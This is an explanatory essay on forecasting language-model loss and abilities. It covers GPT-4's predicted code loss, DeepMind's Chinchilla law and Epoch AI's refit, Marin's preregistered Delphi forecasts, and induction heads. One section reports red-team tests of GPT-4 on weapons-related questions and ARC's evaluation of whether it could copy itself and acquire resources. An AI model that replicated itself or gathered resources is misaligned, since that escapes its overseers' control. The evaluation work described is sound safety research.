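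OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then forecast GPT-4's results from models with at most a thousandth of its compute, and says it registered the forecasts before training finished. The published plot covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

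This is good evidence that developers can sometimes forecast an ability, though the result may not hold for other models and tests. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) describes a similar exercise with Pythia, a family of openly available models. The researchers used models trained with less compute to predict the pass rates of the largest one, and the forecasts were useful only when those models had at least about a hundredth of its compute. OpenAI's forecast spanned a compute gap ten times larger. Task forecasts have a mixed record overall, as a later section describes.

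### Abilities that small models never show

The method works only if small models solve each problem at least occasionally. If a model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts.

Suppose a small model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a million attempts. A developer who lets it try 1,000 times will almost certainly see no successes. That result rules out a pass rate above about 0.3 per cent, but the developer still can't tell whether the rate is one in ten thousand, one in a million or zero. The small model's score on the formula's scale could be 6, 14 or infinite, and each would lead to a different forecast for the large model.

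More attempts would help, and they are easy to run on programming problems that a computer can mark, but they are much harder to arrange for the abilities that worry safety researchers. To measure whether a model can guide an untrained person through laboratory work, researchers have to recruit people and watch them try, and nobody can do that a million times. The abilities hardest to forecast this way are therefore the ones that small models lack and large models might suddenly have.

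### Hindsight neglect and the bar exam

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave an example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In the example, a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether someone made a good decision. For instance, a man accepts a bet with a 91 per cent chance of losing $900 and a 9 per cent chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The bet was bad because it loses about $819 on average, but a model may call it good because he won.

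Earlier models did worse on this task as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Anyone who extrapolated from the earlier results would have predicted that GPT-4 would do badly. The models in OpenAI's comparison differed in more than their compute, so size may not fully explain the results. Still, an accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss would not have indicated that the trend would reverse.

The exam results show how unevenly abilities can change from one model to the next. OpenAI gave GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5, a range of exams designed for people, and estimated where each would rank among human test takers:

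| Exam | GPT-3.5 score | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 score | GPT-4 percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 213/400 | about 10th | 298/400 | about 90th |
| GRE Quantitative (graduate admissions) | 147/170 | about 25th | 163/170 | about 80th |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced school maths) | 1/5 | 0–7th | 4/5 | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 2/5 | 8th–22nd | 2/5 | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | 260 | below 5th | 392 | below 5th |
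| AMC 10 (school maths contest) | 36/150 | 10th–19th | 30/150 | 6th–12th |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, scores rose from the bottom tenth to the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, stayed the same in English literature and fell slightly on one mathematics contest. No one could have predicted this pattern from a single loss figure. OpenAI thinks the exam abilities came mainly from pretraining, so later training would not explain most of the pattern.

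The bar exam result looks more sudden in percentiles than in marks. GPT-4 scored 85 marks higher than GPT-3.5 on a 400-mark exam, and its percentile rose so far because most human candidates score between the two models. Perhaps OpenAI could have forecast the marks from smaller models, but it reported no such forecast.

### How OpenAI learned about the dangers

OpenAI learned about GPT-4's dangers by testing the model. The company began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month training finished, and more than 50 took part. The *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's document on the model's risks, reports that GPT-4 sometimes saved these testers several hours of research compared with a search engine when they asked about acquiring nuclear, biological and other unconventional weapons. But its answers were often too vague to use, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical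 substances.

One tester connected GPT-4 to a chemistry search engine, a synthesis planner and other tools. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the system found similar chemicals for sale, and the same approach might work for a dangerous compound. The forecast covered only how well GPT-4 would predict code on its own, so it gave no indication of what the model could do with these tools.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without help, and found it ineffective at this. Unlike the loss forecast, these tests measured the abilities in question, but they were incomplete. ARC had only early versions of the model, which it could not train further for the task, and the final version was better in some relevant ways. OpenAI concluded that a reliable judgement would need more experiments.

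Training after the forecast also changed the model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that the released GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content, and attributes the improvement to its safety measures. The base model's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but post-training made that match considerably worse. OpenAI also warned that further training, or prompting a model to reason step by step, could produce jumps in ability from the same base model.

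### What OpenAI kept private

OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method, citing competition and safety. The plot of the loss forecast sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so readers cannot tell the true amount. The report also omits the fitted values of a, b and c, and the test text was private. So outsiders could not repeat the forecast, or refit it as they later did with some published scaling laws.

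One outside forecaster's experience shows how little outsiders could check. In February 2023, the forecaster estimated GPT-4's compute and used a published scaling law to predict a loss of 1.87 nats per word. The forecaster then used the link between loss and scores in earlier models to predict a score of 79.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent. The forecast was 7 percentage points too low, so it implied about 50 per cent more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave.

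There was no published figure for GPT-4's loss on general text, so the forecaster then checked the predicted loss of 1.87 by working backwards from the MMLU score, which gave 1.85. The two figures are very close, but this is not an independent check, because it assumes the same link between loss and test scores that the forecast relied on. The forecaster also read a loss of about 1.2 bits per word from OpenAI's plot and converted it to 1.73 nats, when the correct figure is about 0.83. Even the correct figure would not have helped much, because it was for code.

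### Later plans to forecast abilities

OpenAI saw a need to forecast abilities as well as loss. It wrote that "accurately predicting future capabilities is important for safety", because developers could then make better decisions about a model before training it. It planned to register predictions for a range of abilities before large training runs, and hoped other developers would do the same.

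Forecasting later became part of some safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* assigns a dedicated team to forecast risks as well as test for them. The *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, hosted by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, would have a developer use scaling laws to estimate how much compute its models would need to exceed set ability thresholds. This is more useful to forecast than loss, although, according to the framework itself, simple tests only approximate dangerous abilities.

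Planning to make forecasts is different from making one with a date and a number. A company can also register its predictions internally and never publish them, so outsiders can't easily judge how far developers have carried out such plans. Marin, an open research project, later made forecasts that outsiders could check.

### What the forecast was good evidence for

OpenAI made the loss forecast to test its training system, and the close match was good evidence that the system was working as planned. A badly chosen learning rate, corrupted data or a software fault that appeared only at large scale would probably have raised GPT-4's loss above the curve. If a close match was 90 per cent likely with a working system and 10 per cent likely with a seriously faulty one, the Kemeny–Oppenheim measure would be 0.8, compared with 0.03 in the first section's example of a dangerous ability. These probabilities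 are invented, but the two cases do differ, because a serious training fault usually affects the loss and a rare dangerous ability may barely affect it.

The match did not show that every part of the system was sound. A fault that affected only GPT-4's handling of Welsh, for example, might not have changed its loss on code. The match also did not show that other developers could forecast loss as accurately. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the promise of predicting large runs from small ones as "difficult to keep", and cites a survey that found published scaling-law estimates hard to reproduce. OpenAI's success may owe a lot to the effort it put into making its training predictable, but nobody outside the company can tell how much because the details are private.

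## The Chinchilla law and Marin's Delphi: forecasts that outsiders could check

Outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, but they can check some other work on predicting loss. DeepMind published its Chinchilla scaling law in 2022, and two years later outside researchers found a mistake in how the company had fitted it. Marin, an open research project, registered a forecast before it trained the largest of its Delphi models, and in 2026 it released the models, the data recipe and the training records.

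### The Chinchilla law

A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a large model trained on little text and a smaller model trained on more. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes this choice as the core of what scaling laws are about. To find the best balance, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted this formula:

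L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the irreducible loss. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so compute C is roughly 6ND. For a given C, the loss is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N shows how the best model size grows with compute:

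N grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β)

The best amount of data grows as C^(1−a). If α and β are equal, a is one half, and a developer with 100 times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

DeepMind estimated the best balance in three ways. It trained models of set sizes on varying amounts of text, varied the model size within set compute budgets, and fitted the formula to its models' final losses. It then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. Training Chinchilla took about as much compute as training DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times as large. Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, compared with 60 per cent for Gopher.

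### Rebuilding the data from a figure

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to repeat DeepMind's formula fit without DeepMind's table of losses. They used a scatter plot that DeepMind had published, in which each dot was a training run. The dot's position gave the model's size and compute, and its colour gave the loss. They extracted the coordinates of every dot from the plot file and matched each colour to the scale beside the plot. The scale had only 256 shades, which limited the accuracy of the recovered losses to about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs and left five unusual ones out of their main fit.

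Their fit to the remaining 240 runs differed from DeepMind's:

| Quantity | DeepMind's fit | Besiroglu and colleagues' fit |
|---|---|---|
| E (irreducible loss) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| a (growth of model size with compute) | 0.454 | 0.513 |
| Best tokens per parameter | about 70 | about 20 |

For a small model with a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, both formulas give a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla itself, which used nearly 5,000 times as much compute, DeepMind's formula gives 1.92 and the refit gives 1.97. The formulas differ even more on the irreducible loss, and so on how much further the loss can fall.

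DeepMind's confidence intervals were also far too narrow. DeepMind reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for a, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues got a range about 50 times as wide from their 240 runs. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so an interval as narrow as DeepMind's would require about 2,500 times as many runs as theirs, or 600,000 runs. DeepMind probably used fewer than 500.

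The main cause was that DeepMind's program averaged the error over all the runs instead of summing it. The program fitted the formula by adjusting the constants step by step until further steps hardly reduced the error. Averaging divided each improvement by several hundred, so the program stopped too soon. DeepMind got its confidence intervals by refitting the formula many times to random resamples of its data. Each refit stopped with the constants still near their starting values, so the answers were all nearly the same. One of DeepMind's lead authors confirmed this explanation after the first version of the re-analysis came out.

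Rounding introduced a further error for anyone who used the published formula. DeepMind's paper gave β as 0.28, but a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. With 100 billion training tokens, the rounded exponent makes the data term about 13 per cent too large, which adds about 0.04 nats to the predicted loss.

DeepMind's main advice still holds. The refit and DeepMind's other two methods all imply that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, and that about 20 tokens per parameter is a good ratio. The mistake did Chinchilla little harm, because DeepMind had followed the other two methods. If it had followed the faulty fit, it would have used the same compute to train a model of about 37 billion parameters on about 2.6 trillion tokens. By the refitted formula, that model's loss would have been only about 0.004 nats higher than Chinchilla's.

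The right ratio for much larger models is less certain. At 10²⁶ training operations, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, so the best model could have anywhere from 2 trillion parameters down to about 650 billion. They also cite a finding by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the best ratio depends on data quality.

The formula has a limited range. As the amount of data approaches zero, it gives an infinite loss, although a model that has learned nothing can treat all tokens as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, its loss would be ln 128,256, or about 11.8 nats. The formula also implies that a larger model is always better for a given amount of text, but a model that is too large for its data can memorise the text and predict new text worse. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside had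 very little data for the size of their models, and some had losses up to 70 per cent higher than other runs with similar compute.

### Why Kaplan's law gave different advice

In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published the first widely used scaling laws for language models. Their experiments, described in Wolfe's *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The losses fell along smooth curves. According to KubeDojo's *The Scaling Laws*, when compute was allocated optimally, the loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.050), where C is compute, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 per cent.

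Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models. In their fit, the best model size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.73. A developer with 100 times the compute would make the model 29 times as large but train it on only 3.5 times as much text. DeepMind later recommended increasing both tenfold. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

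DeepMind suspected that the learning rate explained the difference. Developers usually lower it over the course of training, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for short and long runs. Porian and colleagues (2024) tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and changing one part of the method at a time. They found three other causes. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the computation in the model's last layer, had used too long a warm-up (the opening phase in which the learning rate rises) for small models, and had not tuned the training settings separately for each model size. Once Porian and colleagues corrected these, their results agreed closely with DeepMind's, and lowering the learning rate was not essential to that agreement.

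Pearce and Song (2024) emphasised that Kaplan and colleagues had left the embedding table, which converts each token into a list of numbers, out of their parameter counts. In a small model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a width of 512 and six layers, that table has about 26 million parameters and the layers only 19 million. In GPT-3, the table is less than half a per cent of the total. Leaving it out therefore greatly understates the size of small models but hardly affects large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted trend. Froude's friction values had a similar flaw, since the flow along his planks differed in kind from the flow along a ship.

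A developer who followed Kaplan's advice could still have forecast its own model's loss accurately, because the forecast only had to describe models trained that way. But the forecast would not have shown how good a model someone else could train with the same compute. So even if a developer's forecasts are accurate, its claim that a certain amount of compute is too little to produce a dangerous ability could be wrong, because a better training method may need less.

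### Luck and tuning in the small runs

Mistakes like DeepMind's are hard to find when developers publish too little. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling trends and found that 45 described the trend with a power law, but that most left out details needed to reproduce the result.

Even when the method is fully described, two runs of the same recipe finish with slightly different losses, because each model starts with random weights and reads its training text in a random order. Extrapolation can magnify these differences. In the first section's example, the largest of the three small runs had a loss of 2.646 before rounding. A curve through the three points predicts a loss of 2.30 for the large model, but it would predict 2.25 if that small run had finished 0.01 lower, and 2.34 if it had finished 0.01 higher. Using more small runs reduces this problem,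 and repeating some of them with different random starts shows how large it is.

If a developer tunes each model by trying only a few training configurations, the best configuration found may be good at one size and poor at the next, so differences in loss reflect both model size and luck in tuning. A reviewer who sees a smooth curve therefore also needs to know how many configurations the developer tried and whether it tuned the small models as thoroughly as the large one.

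The usual error bars don't fully account for such problems. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, point out that standard confidence intervals assume that the fitted formula has the right form and that the errors follow a bell curve. In their simulation, these intervals were too narrow at compute budgets beyond those used in the fit. A developer's forecast may therefore be less reliable than its error bars suggest.

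### Marin's preregistered forecast

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford University in 2024, and it is now part of Open Athena, a non-profit organisation. Its Delphi suite is a family of models trained with one recipe, along with a scaling law that uses the smaller models to predict the larger ones. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the card that accompanies one of the smaller models, describes how the project made its forecast. (Will Held and the Marin community give a fuller account in a post called *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*.)

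Marin trained small models at several compute budgets, starting at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations. Within each budget it varied the model size, as DeepMind had done in one of its methods. It also trained models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ operations to test the scaling law, and repeated some of these runs with different random starts. The largest model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 628 billion tokens, according to Marin's *About Delphi*. That is about 25 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20.

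Marin registered its forecast for the largest model in advance and reports that the final loss was within 0.2 per cent of it. Training that model took about 300 times as much compute as the runs used to make the forecast.

Marin also had to choose good training settings for a model it could afford to train only a few times. It used a rule, related to the μP method described earlier, for carrying settings from small models to large ones. The rule also corrects for the length of training by making the learning rate inversely proportional to the 0.3 power of the number of tokens. Going from Marin's reference length of 2.5 billion tokens to 628 billion would, by itself, cut the learning rate to about a fifth. If the rule had failed at large scale, the model would probably have trained badly and its loss would have finished above the forecast, so the result is evidence for the rule as well as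 for the scaling law.

Marin's forecast was wrong by only 0.2 per cent. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 1/300 of the compute of Delphi's largest would have a loss of about 2.42, and the largest about 2.03, so a forecast that the loss would stay the same would have been wrong by about 19 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because Marin used different data, but they imply that Marin predicted about 99 per cent of the improvement. This is strong evidence that a small team can forecast loss accurately over a large gap in compute.

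The accuracy probably depends on making the small runs large enough. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, an analysis that other researchers can adjust, fits curves to Delphi models after further training and tests the predictions at 10²¹ and 10²² operations. Removing the largest of the small models makes the predictions worse, and removing more makes the fit fail. The analysis concerns a later stage of training, but the difficulty applies to any extrapolation because a narrower range of small runs gives a poorer estimate of the slope.

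### What an error of 0.2 per cent means

On a total loss of 2.0, an error of 0.2 per cent is 0.004 nats. That sounds negligible, but, as with the plot of GPT-4's loss, a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in compute. If R is the reducible loss, b the size of the exponent and δ the error, the extra compute needed to lower the loss by δ is

(1 − δ/R)^(−1/b) − 1

as a fraction of the original compute. With a reducible loss of 0.5 and an exponent of 0.05, the fraction is (1 − 0.008)^(−20) − 1, or about 17 per cent.

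The answer depends heavily on the curve. The table shows the same calculation for that example, for the refitted Chinchilla formula at the size of Delphi's largest model, and for Kaplan's exponent, which comes from a law with no irreducible loss. None of these is Delphi's own curve.

| Assumed curve | Total loss | Reducible loss | Exponent | Extra compute for 0.2% lower loss | Extra compute for 1% lower loss |
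|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 17% | 126% |
| Refitted Chinchilla | 2.03 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 11% | 73% |
| Kaplan, no irreducible loss | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 4% | 22% |

For planning a training run, an error equivalent to 4 or even 17 per cent of the compute is small. An error of 1 per cent of the loss is more serious, because on two of these curves it is equivalent to most of the compute for another training run, or more. Developers who report a forecast's error as a percentage of the total loss should therefore also give the fitted curve, so that readers can convert the error into compute.

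The percentage also depends on the irreducible loss. On text that is hard to predict, such as random serial numbers, the irreducible loss is large, so the same error in forecasting the reducible loss would be a smaller share of the total. Two developers could forecast the reducible loss equally well and report very different percentages.

### Forecasts for Marin's later models

Marin next trained a different type of model, a mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters to save computation. The model, trained in spring 2026, has 129 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for any one token. Its training used 10²³ operations, the same number as the largest Delphi model. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, gave the forecast as 2.252. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the run finished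 within 1 per cent of the forecast, so its loss was between about 2.23 and 2.27. An online digest that reproduced Liang's post says the model did better than predicted, which would put the loss between about 2.23 and 2.252.

A limit of 1 per cent is much looser than Delphi's 0.2 per cent, though the actual error may have been well below it. The new recipe was also a real test of forecasting, because the old curve no longer applied and Marin had to fit a new one to new small runs. Hall puts the theoretical speed-up over the Delphi recipe at 6.7 times. If this means the new recipe reaches the same loss with 6.7 times less compute, a forecast from the old recipe would have been about 0.06 nats, or 3 per cent, too high by the refitted Chinchilla formula.

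In August 2026 Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters (23 billion active) on 18 trillion tokens. The run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, 25 times as many as Delphi's largest model. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the project used runs 300 times smaller to publicly predict the model's loss on Paloma, a standard collection of texts. Anyone can obtain those texts, whereas OpenAI measured GPT-4's loss on private code.

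Open Athena described this prediction as a lower bound on performance, because the team planned to keep improving the model during training. A bound is harder to prove wrong than a single figure. If the final loss is well below the prediction, the improvements may have worked, or the forecast may have been too pessimistic, and the final loss alone can't show which. To find out, Marin could estimate the effect of each change in advance, or train a copy of the model without the change for a while and compare the losses.

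The run finished on 5 November 2026. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, marks several changes on the run's loss curve, including two to the mixture of training data and two to the length of text the model processes at once. Both kinds of change can affect the loss on Paloma, so a fair comparison with the forecast has to allow for them. Dial also gives the team's formula for the learning rate, which was fitted to smaller runs. The forecast for the large model therefore relied on extrapolating good settings as well as loss.

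Hall writes that, thanks to smooth scaling laws and stable settings, "we know almost exactly what model we'll be getting". This is a reasonable description of the loss. Marin's earlier 32-billion-parameter model had sudden jumps in its loss, and the team had to change the architecture partway through. The project has since become much better at controlling its training. The Delphi models are base models with no safety training. Marin also forecasts some of their test scores, but this requires an additional step to get from loss to scores.

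### Preregistration, re-analysis and replication

A developer that preregisters a forecast can't adjust it to fit the result. But the developer could still measure the loss incorrectly, or register several forecasts privately and reveal only the best. Marin makes this kind of selective reporting harder by planning and logging its runs in public.

In a re-analysis, outsiders redo the calculations from the developer's own results, as Besiroglu and colleagues did. This takes little compute and can expose mistakes in fitting or statistics, but not faults in the training runs themselves, such as test text that leaked into the training data, because the reported losses already include the effects of those faults. Besiroglu and colleagues could do their re-analysis only because DeepMind's plot file happened to store the position and colour of each dot.

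Replication means training the models again. Marin has released what this would take, including the code, the model checkpoints (saved copies), the figures behind its plots with links to the training logs, and programs that rebuild the training data from public sources. At 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic rate for an Nvidia H100 chip, a run of 3 × 10²⁰ operations takes about 200 chip-hours, and the largest Delphi run would take about 70,000. A university group could afford to repeat many of the small runs, fit its own curve and compare the prediction with the loss of Marin's released model. This would check most of the forecast without repeating the largest run.

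A loss forecast is unusually easy for outsiders to check, because the result is one number that anyone with the model and the text can measure again. But publishing the evidence only helps if someone has the time and skill to examine it. The Chinchilla mistake went uncorrected for about two years, even though DeepMind's own methods gave conflicting results, with one implying about 70 tokens per parameter and the others about 20.

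### What a frontier developer would have to publish

The largest commercial training runs use far more computation than Delphi's. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That is about 5,000 times as many as the largest Delphi model used and 200 times as many as Marin's 535-billion-parameter model. To forecast such a run from models trained with 300 times less computation, a developer would need to train a model with about 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 17 times as many as Delphi's largest. Marin's success shows that the method can work across a wide gap in computation, but it does not test the method at the scale of the most capable models.

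For outsiders to check a forecast for a frontier model as thoroughly as they can check Delphi's, the developer would have to publish the compute, model size, amount of data and final loss of every small run, including failed ones. It would also have to say how many settings it tried at each size and release the code that fitted the curve. The forecast should have a date, an error range and a named test text, and the developer should commit to reporting the large model's final loss whatever it is. The developer would also need to date any changes it made during the large run and estimate their effect.

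Some of this is possible without giving away secrets early. A developer can put its forecast in a file and publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone with the file can compute but that reveals nothing useful about its contents. When the developer releases the file after training, anyone can check that it produces the same code, which proves that the forecast existed in advance. The developer must also release every other file whose hash it published for the same run, because otherwise it could register ten forecasts and reveal only the one that came closest.

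Developers would find the small runs harder to share, because the losses would show competitors how efficient their training recipe is. They could instead give the records to an outside reviewer under a confidentiality agreement. The public would then have to trust the reviewer, but a reviewer with the complete records could find a mistake like DeepMind's much more easily than Besiroglu and colleagues did from the colours of dots in a plot.

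## Induction heads and 255 open models: what an average over tokens hides

As the first section showed, an ability that affects very few tokens barely changes the average loss. The change can be far smaller than the error in even a very accurate forecast. Suppose an ability affects one token in every 100,000 of a held-out set, and the loss on those tokens falls from 6 nats to 1 when a new model gains it (the right token's probability rises from about 0.25 per cent to 37 per cent). The average loss then falls by 0.00005 nats. Marin's forecast for its largest Delphi model was off by up to 0.2 per cent, or roughly 0.004 nats, which is 80 times as large. The forecast would have looked just as accurate if the model had not gained the ability.

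An improvement of 5 nats would have to affect about one token in 1,250 to move the average by as much as the forecast error. Basic grammar affects far more tokens than that, but knowledge of how to grow a particular virus affects far fewer.

### The loss as a weighted sum

If we sort the tokens of a held-out set into groups, the loss is

L = f₁L₁ + f₂L₂ + … + fₖLₖ

where f₁ is the first group's share of the tokens, L₁ is the average loss within that group, and so on. A change in the total is the sum of the changes in the groups, each multiplied by its share. Many different sets of changes therefore give the same total, as in these invented examples:

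| What changes | Calculation | Change in average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every token becomes slightly easier to predict | 100% × (−0.01) | −0.01 |
| One subject, 1% of the text, becomes much easier | 1% × (−1.00) | −0.01 |
| A tenth of the tokens improve and a fifth get worse | 10% × (−0.30) + 20% × (+0.10) | −0.01 |

A developer who forecast a fall of 0.01 nats would be right in all three cases.

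A small number of very common tokens account for most of the measured loss, according to *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the collection of texts that Marin later used for its public forecast. The average therefore mainly reflects how well a model predicts common words and punctuation.

Averaging can also turn many sudden changes into a smooth curve. According to *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that neural networks learn separate skills in a fixed order, and that the frequencies of these skills follow a power law. Suppose a model learns the most common skills first, the k-th most common skill affects a share of tokens proportional to 1/k^1.5, and learning any skill lowers the loss by the same amount on each token it affects. After n skills, the remaining reducible loss is roughly proportional to 1/√n,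 so learning four times as many skills halves it. The average loss follows this smooth scaling law even though the model learns each skill all at once. If something like this is true, accurate loss forecasts are no evidence that abilities arrive gradually.

Under the same proposal, a developer might be able to infer a model's abilities from its loss. If every model learned the skills in the same order, the loss would indicate which ones a model had learned. But the developer would need to know that order, which would change with the training data because it would depend on how often the text requires each skill.

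### How induction heads form

Researchers have closely studied one sudden change that was large enough to show in the average loss. It occurs in transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Transformers contain components called attention heads, which copy information at each token from selected places in the earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examines a type of head that lets a model continue a repeated pattern.

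Suppose a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer has already added to each token information about the token before it, so the earlier "Dursley" carries the information that "Mrs" preceded it. A second head, in a later layer, uses this information to attend to "Dursley" and raise its probability as the next token. This second head is called an induction head, and it applies the rule that if B followed A before, B is likely to follow A again. The rule works for any A and B, so Olsson and colleagues could identify induction heads by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens.

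They also measured in-context learning, or how much a model learns from the text in front of it, by subtracting the loss at the 500th token of a text from the loss at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference stayed below 0.15 nats for about the first 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4 nats, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same interval, which was perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of the way through training for the large models.

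The change produced a small bump in the training loss, the only place where the curve stopped flattening steadily. Olsson and colleagues note that the curve averages over many thousands of tokens, so a visible bump means a widespread change in the model's predictions. They add that many abilities people find interesting, such as arithmetic, "would be microscopic on the loss curve".

Even this visible change was a net figure, since predictions improved for some tokens and got worse for others. Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* before and after the change. The model became much better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This is only one passage, but both effects are what one would expect from a head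 that copies earlier patterns.

There is strong evidence that induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning in small models. When Olsson and colleagues removed these heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. One-layer models normally can't form induction heads, which require two heads working in sequence. But when the researchers changed the design so that a single head could also use the preceding token, one-layer models developed in-context learning too. For large models, the evidence is mostly that induction heads and the jump appear together, and Olsson and colleagues say that something else might explain this.

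The formation of induction heads is harder to see in the loss when the loss also averages over tokens they don't help predict. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small transformers trained on a task they could solve by copying the right label from earlier in the input. When induction heads formed in these models, the loss suddenly dropped to almost zero and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. In ordinary text, where copying helps predict only some tokens, the same kind of circuit produced a bump in the loss curve.

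After the bump, the loss of the models Olsson and colleagues studied kept falling, but their in-context learning score stayed at about 0.4 nats. The score was also about the same for models of very different sizes. So a lower loss did not mean a higher score, although Olsson and colleagues note that a gain of 0.4 nats may be harder to achieve for a model that already predicts well. They think in-context learning matters for safety because it makes a model's behaviour after a long input harder to anticipate.

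### Learning that hardly changes the loss

Two studies from 2025 looked for changes too small or too well hidden to make a bump in the loss curve. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers and recorded its loss on each digit of each answer. They then grouped the digits whose losses fell in a similar way during training. The groups largely matched the digits' positions, such as thousands or units, but none isolated the digits that required carrying a one, which made up at most 51 per cent of any group.

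Next they divided each digit's loss into parts, according to the directions in which training had moved the model's weights. Grouping the digits by these parts worked much better, and in the best group 97 per cent of the digits required a carry. About a third of these groups changed suddenly after the overall loss had levelled off, but none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

Similar groups appeared in a model with 40 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, and most were related to grammar. When the part of the loss tied to one direction fell for one group of noun phrases, it rose for another. One of these groups consisted of phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France", and the other of similar-looking phrases such as items in a list.

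However, each group's ordinary loss changed smoothly. The sudden changes appeared only in the parts, which depend on the directions the researchers chose. If a model's predictions about carries improved smoothly overall, nobody using it would have noticed a jump. The study is therefore better evidence about how models learn than about abilities that appear without warning.

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* avoided averaging the loss over different kinds of text. The researchers trained transformers on ten tasks with exact answers, including binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network, and measured the loss only on the answers. On six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a large range of compute and then fell abruptly.

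The researchers studied the flat period with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect specific information in a model's internal activity. For addition, the probes could detect the carry at early positions in the sum while the loss had hardly moved. The researchers then erased this information from models that had learned to add 16-bit numbers. The loss rose from less than a billionth of a nat to 0.03 nats, while erasing something at random had almost no effect. Erasing the next digit of the first number made no difference for 16-bit numbers but raised the loss to 0.79 nats for 32-bit ones.

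So a model can learn useful parts of a skill before the loss reflects them. This is especially likely in these tasks, because knowing one step of an algorithm may not improve the answer until the model knows the rest. In ordinary text, partial understanding usually helps a model predict at least some tokens better.

### An earlier warning from inside the model

If parts of an ability form before the ability itself, a developer who measures those parts might be able to predict the ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this with induction heads. The precursor it used was the head that attaches information about the preceding token to each token, because an induction head can't work without it.

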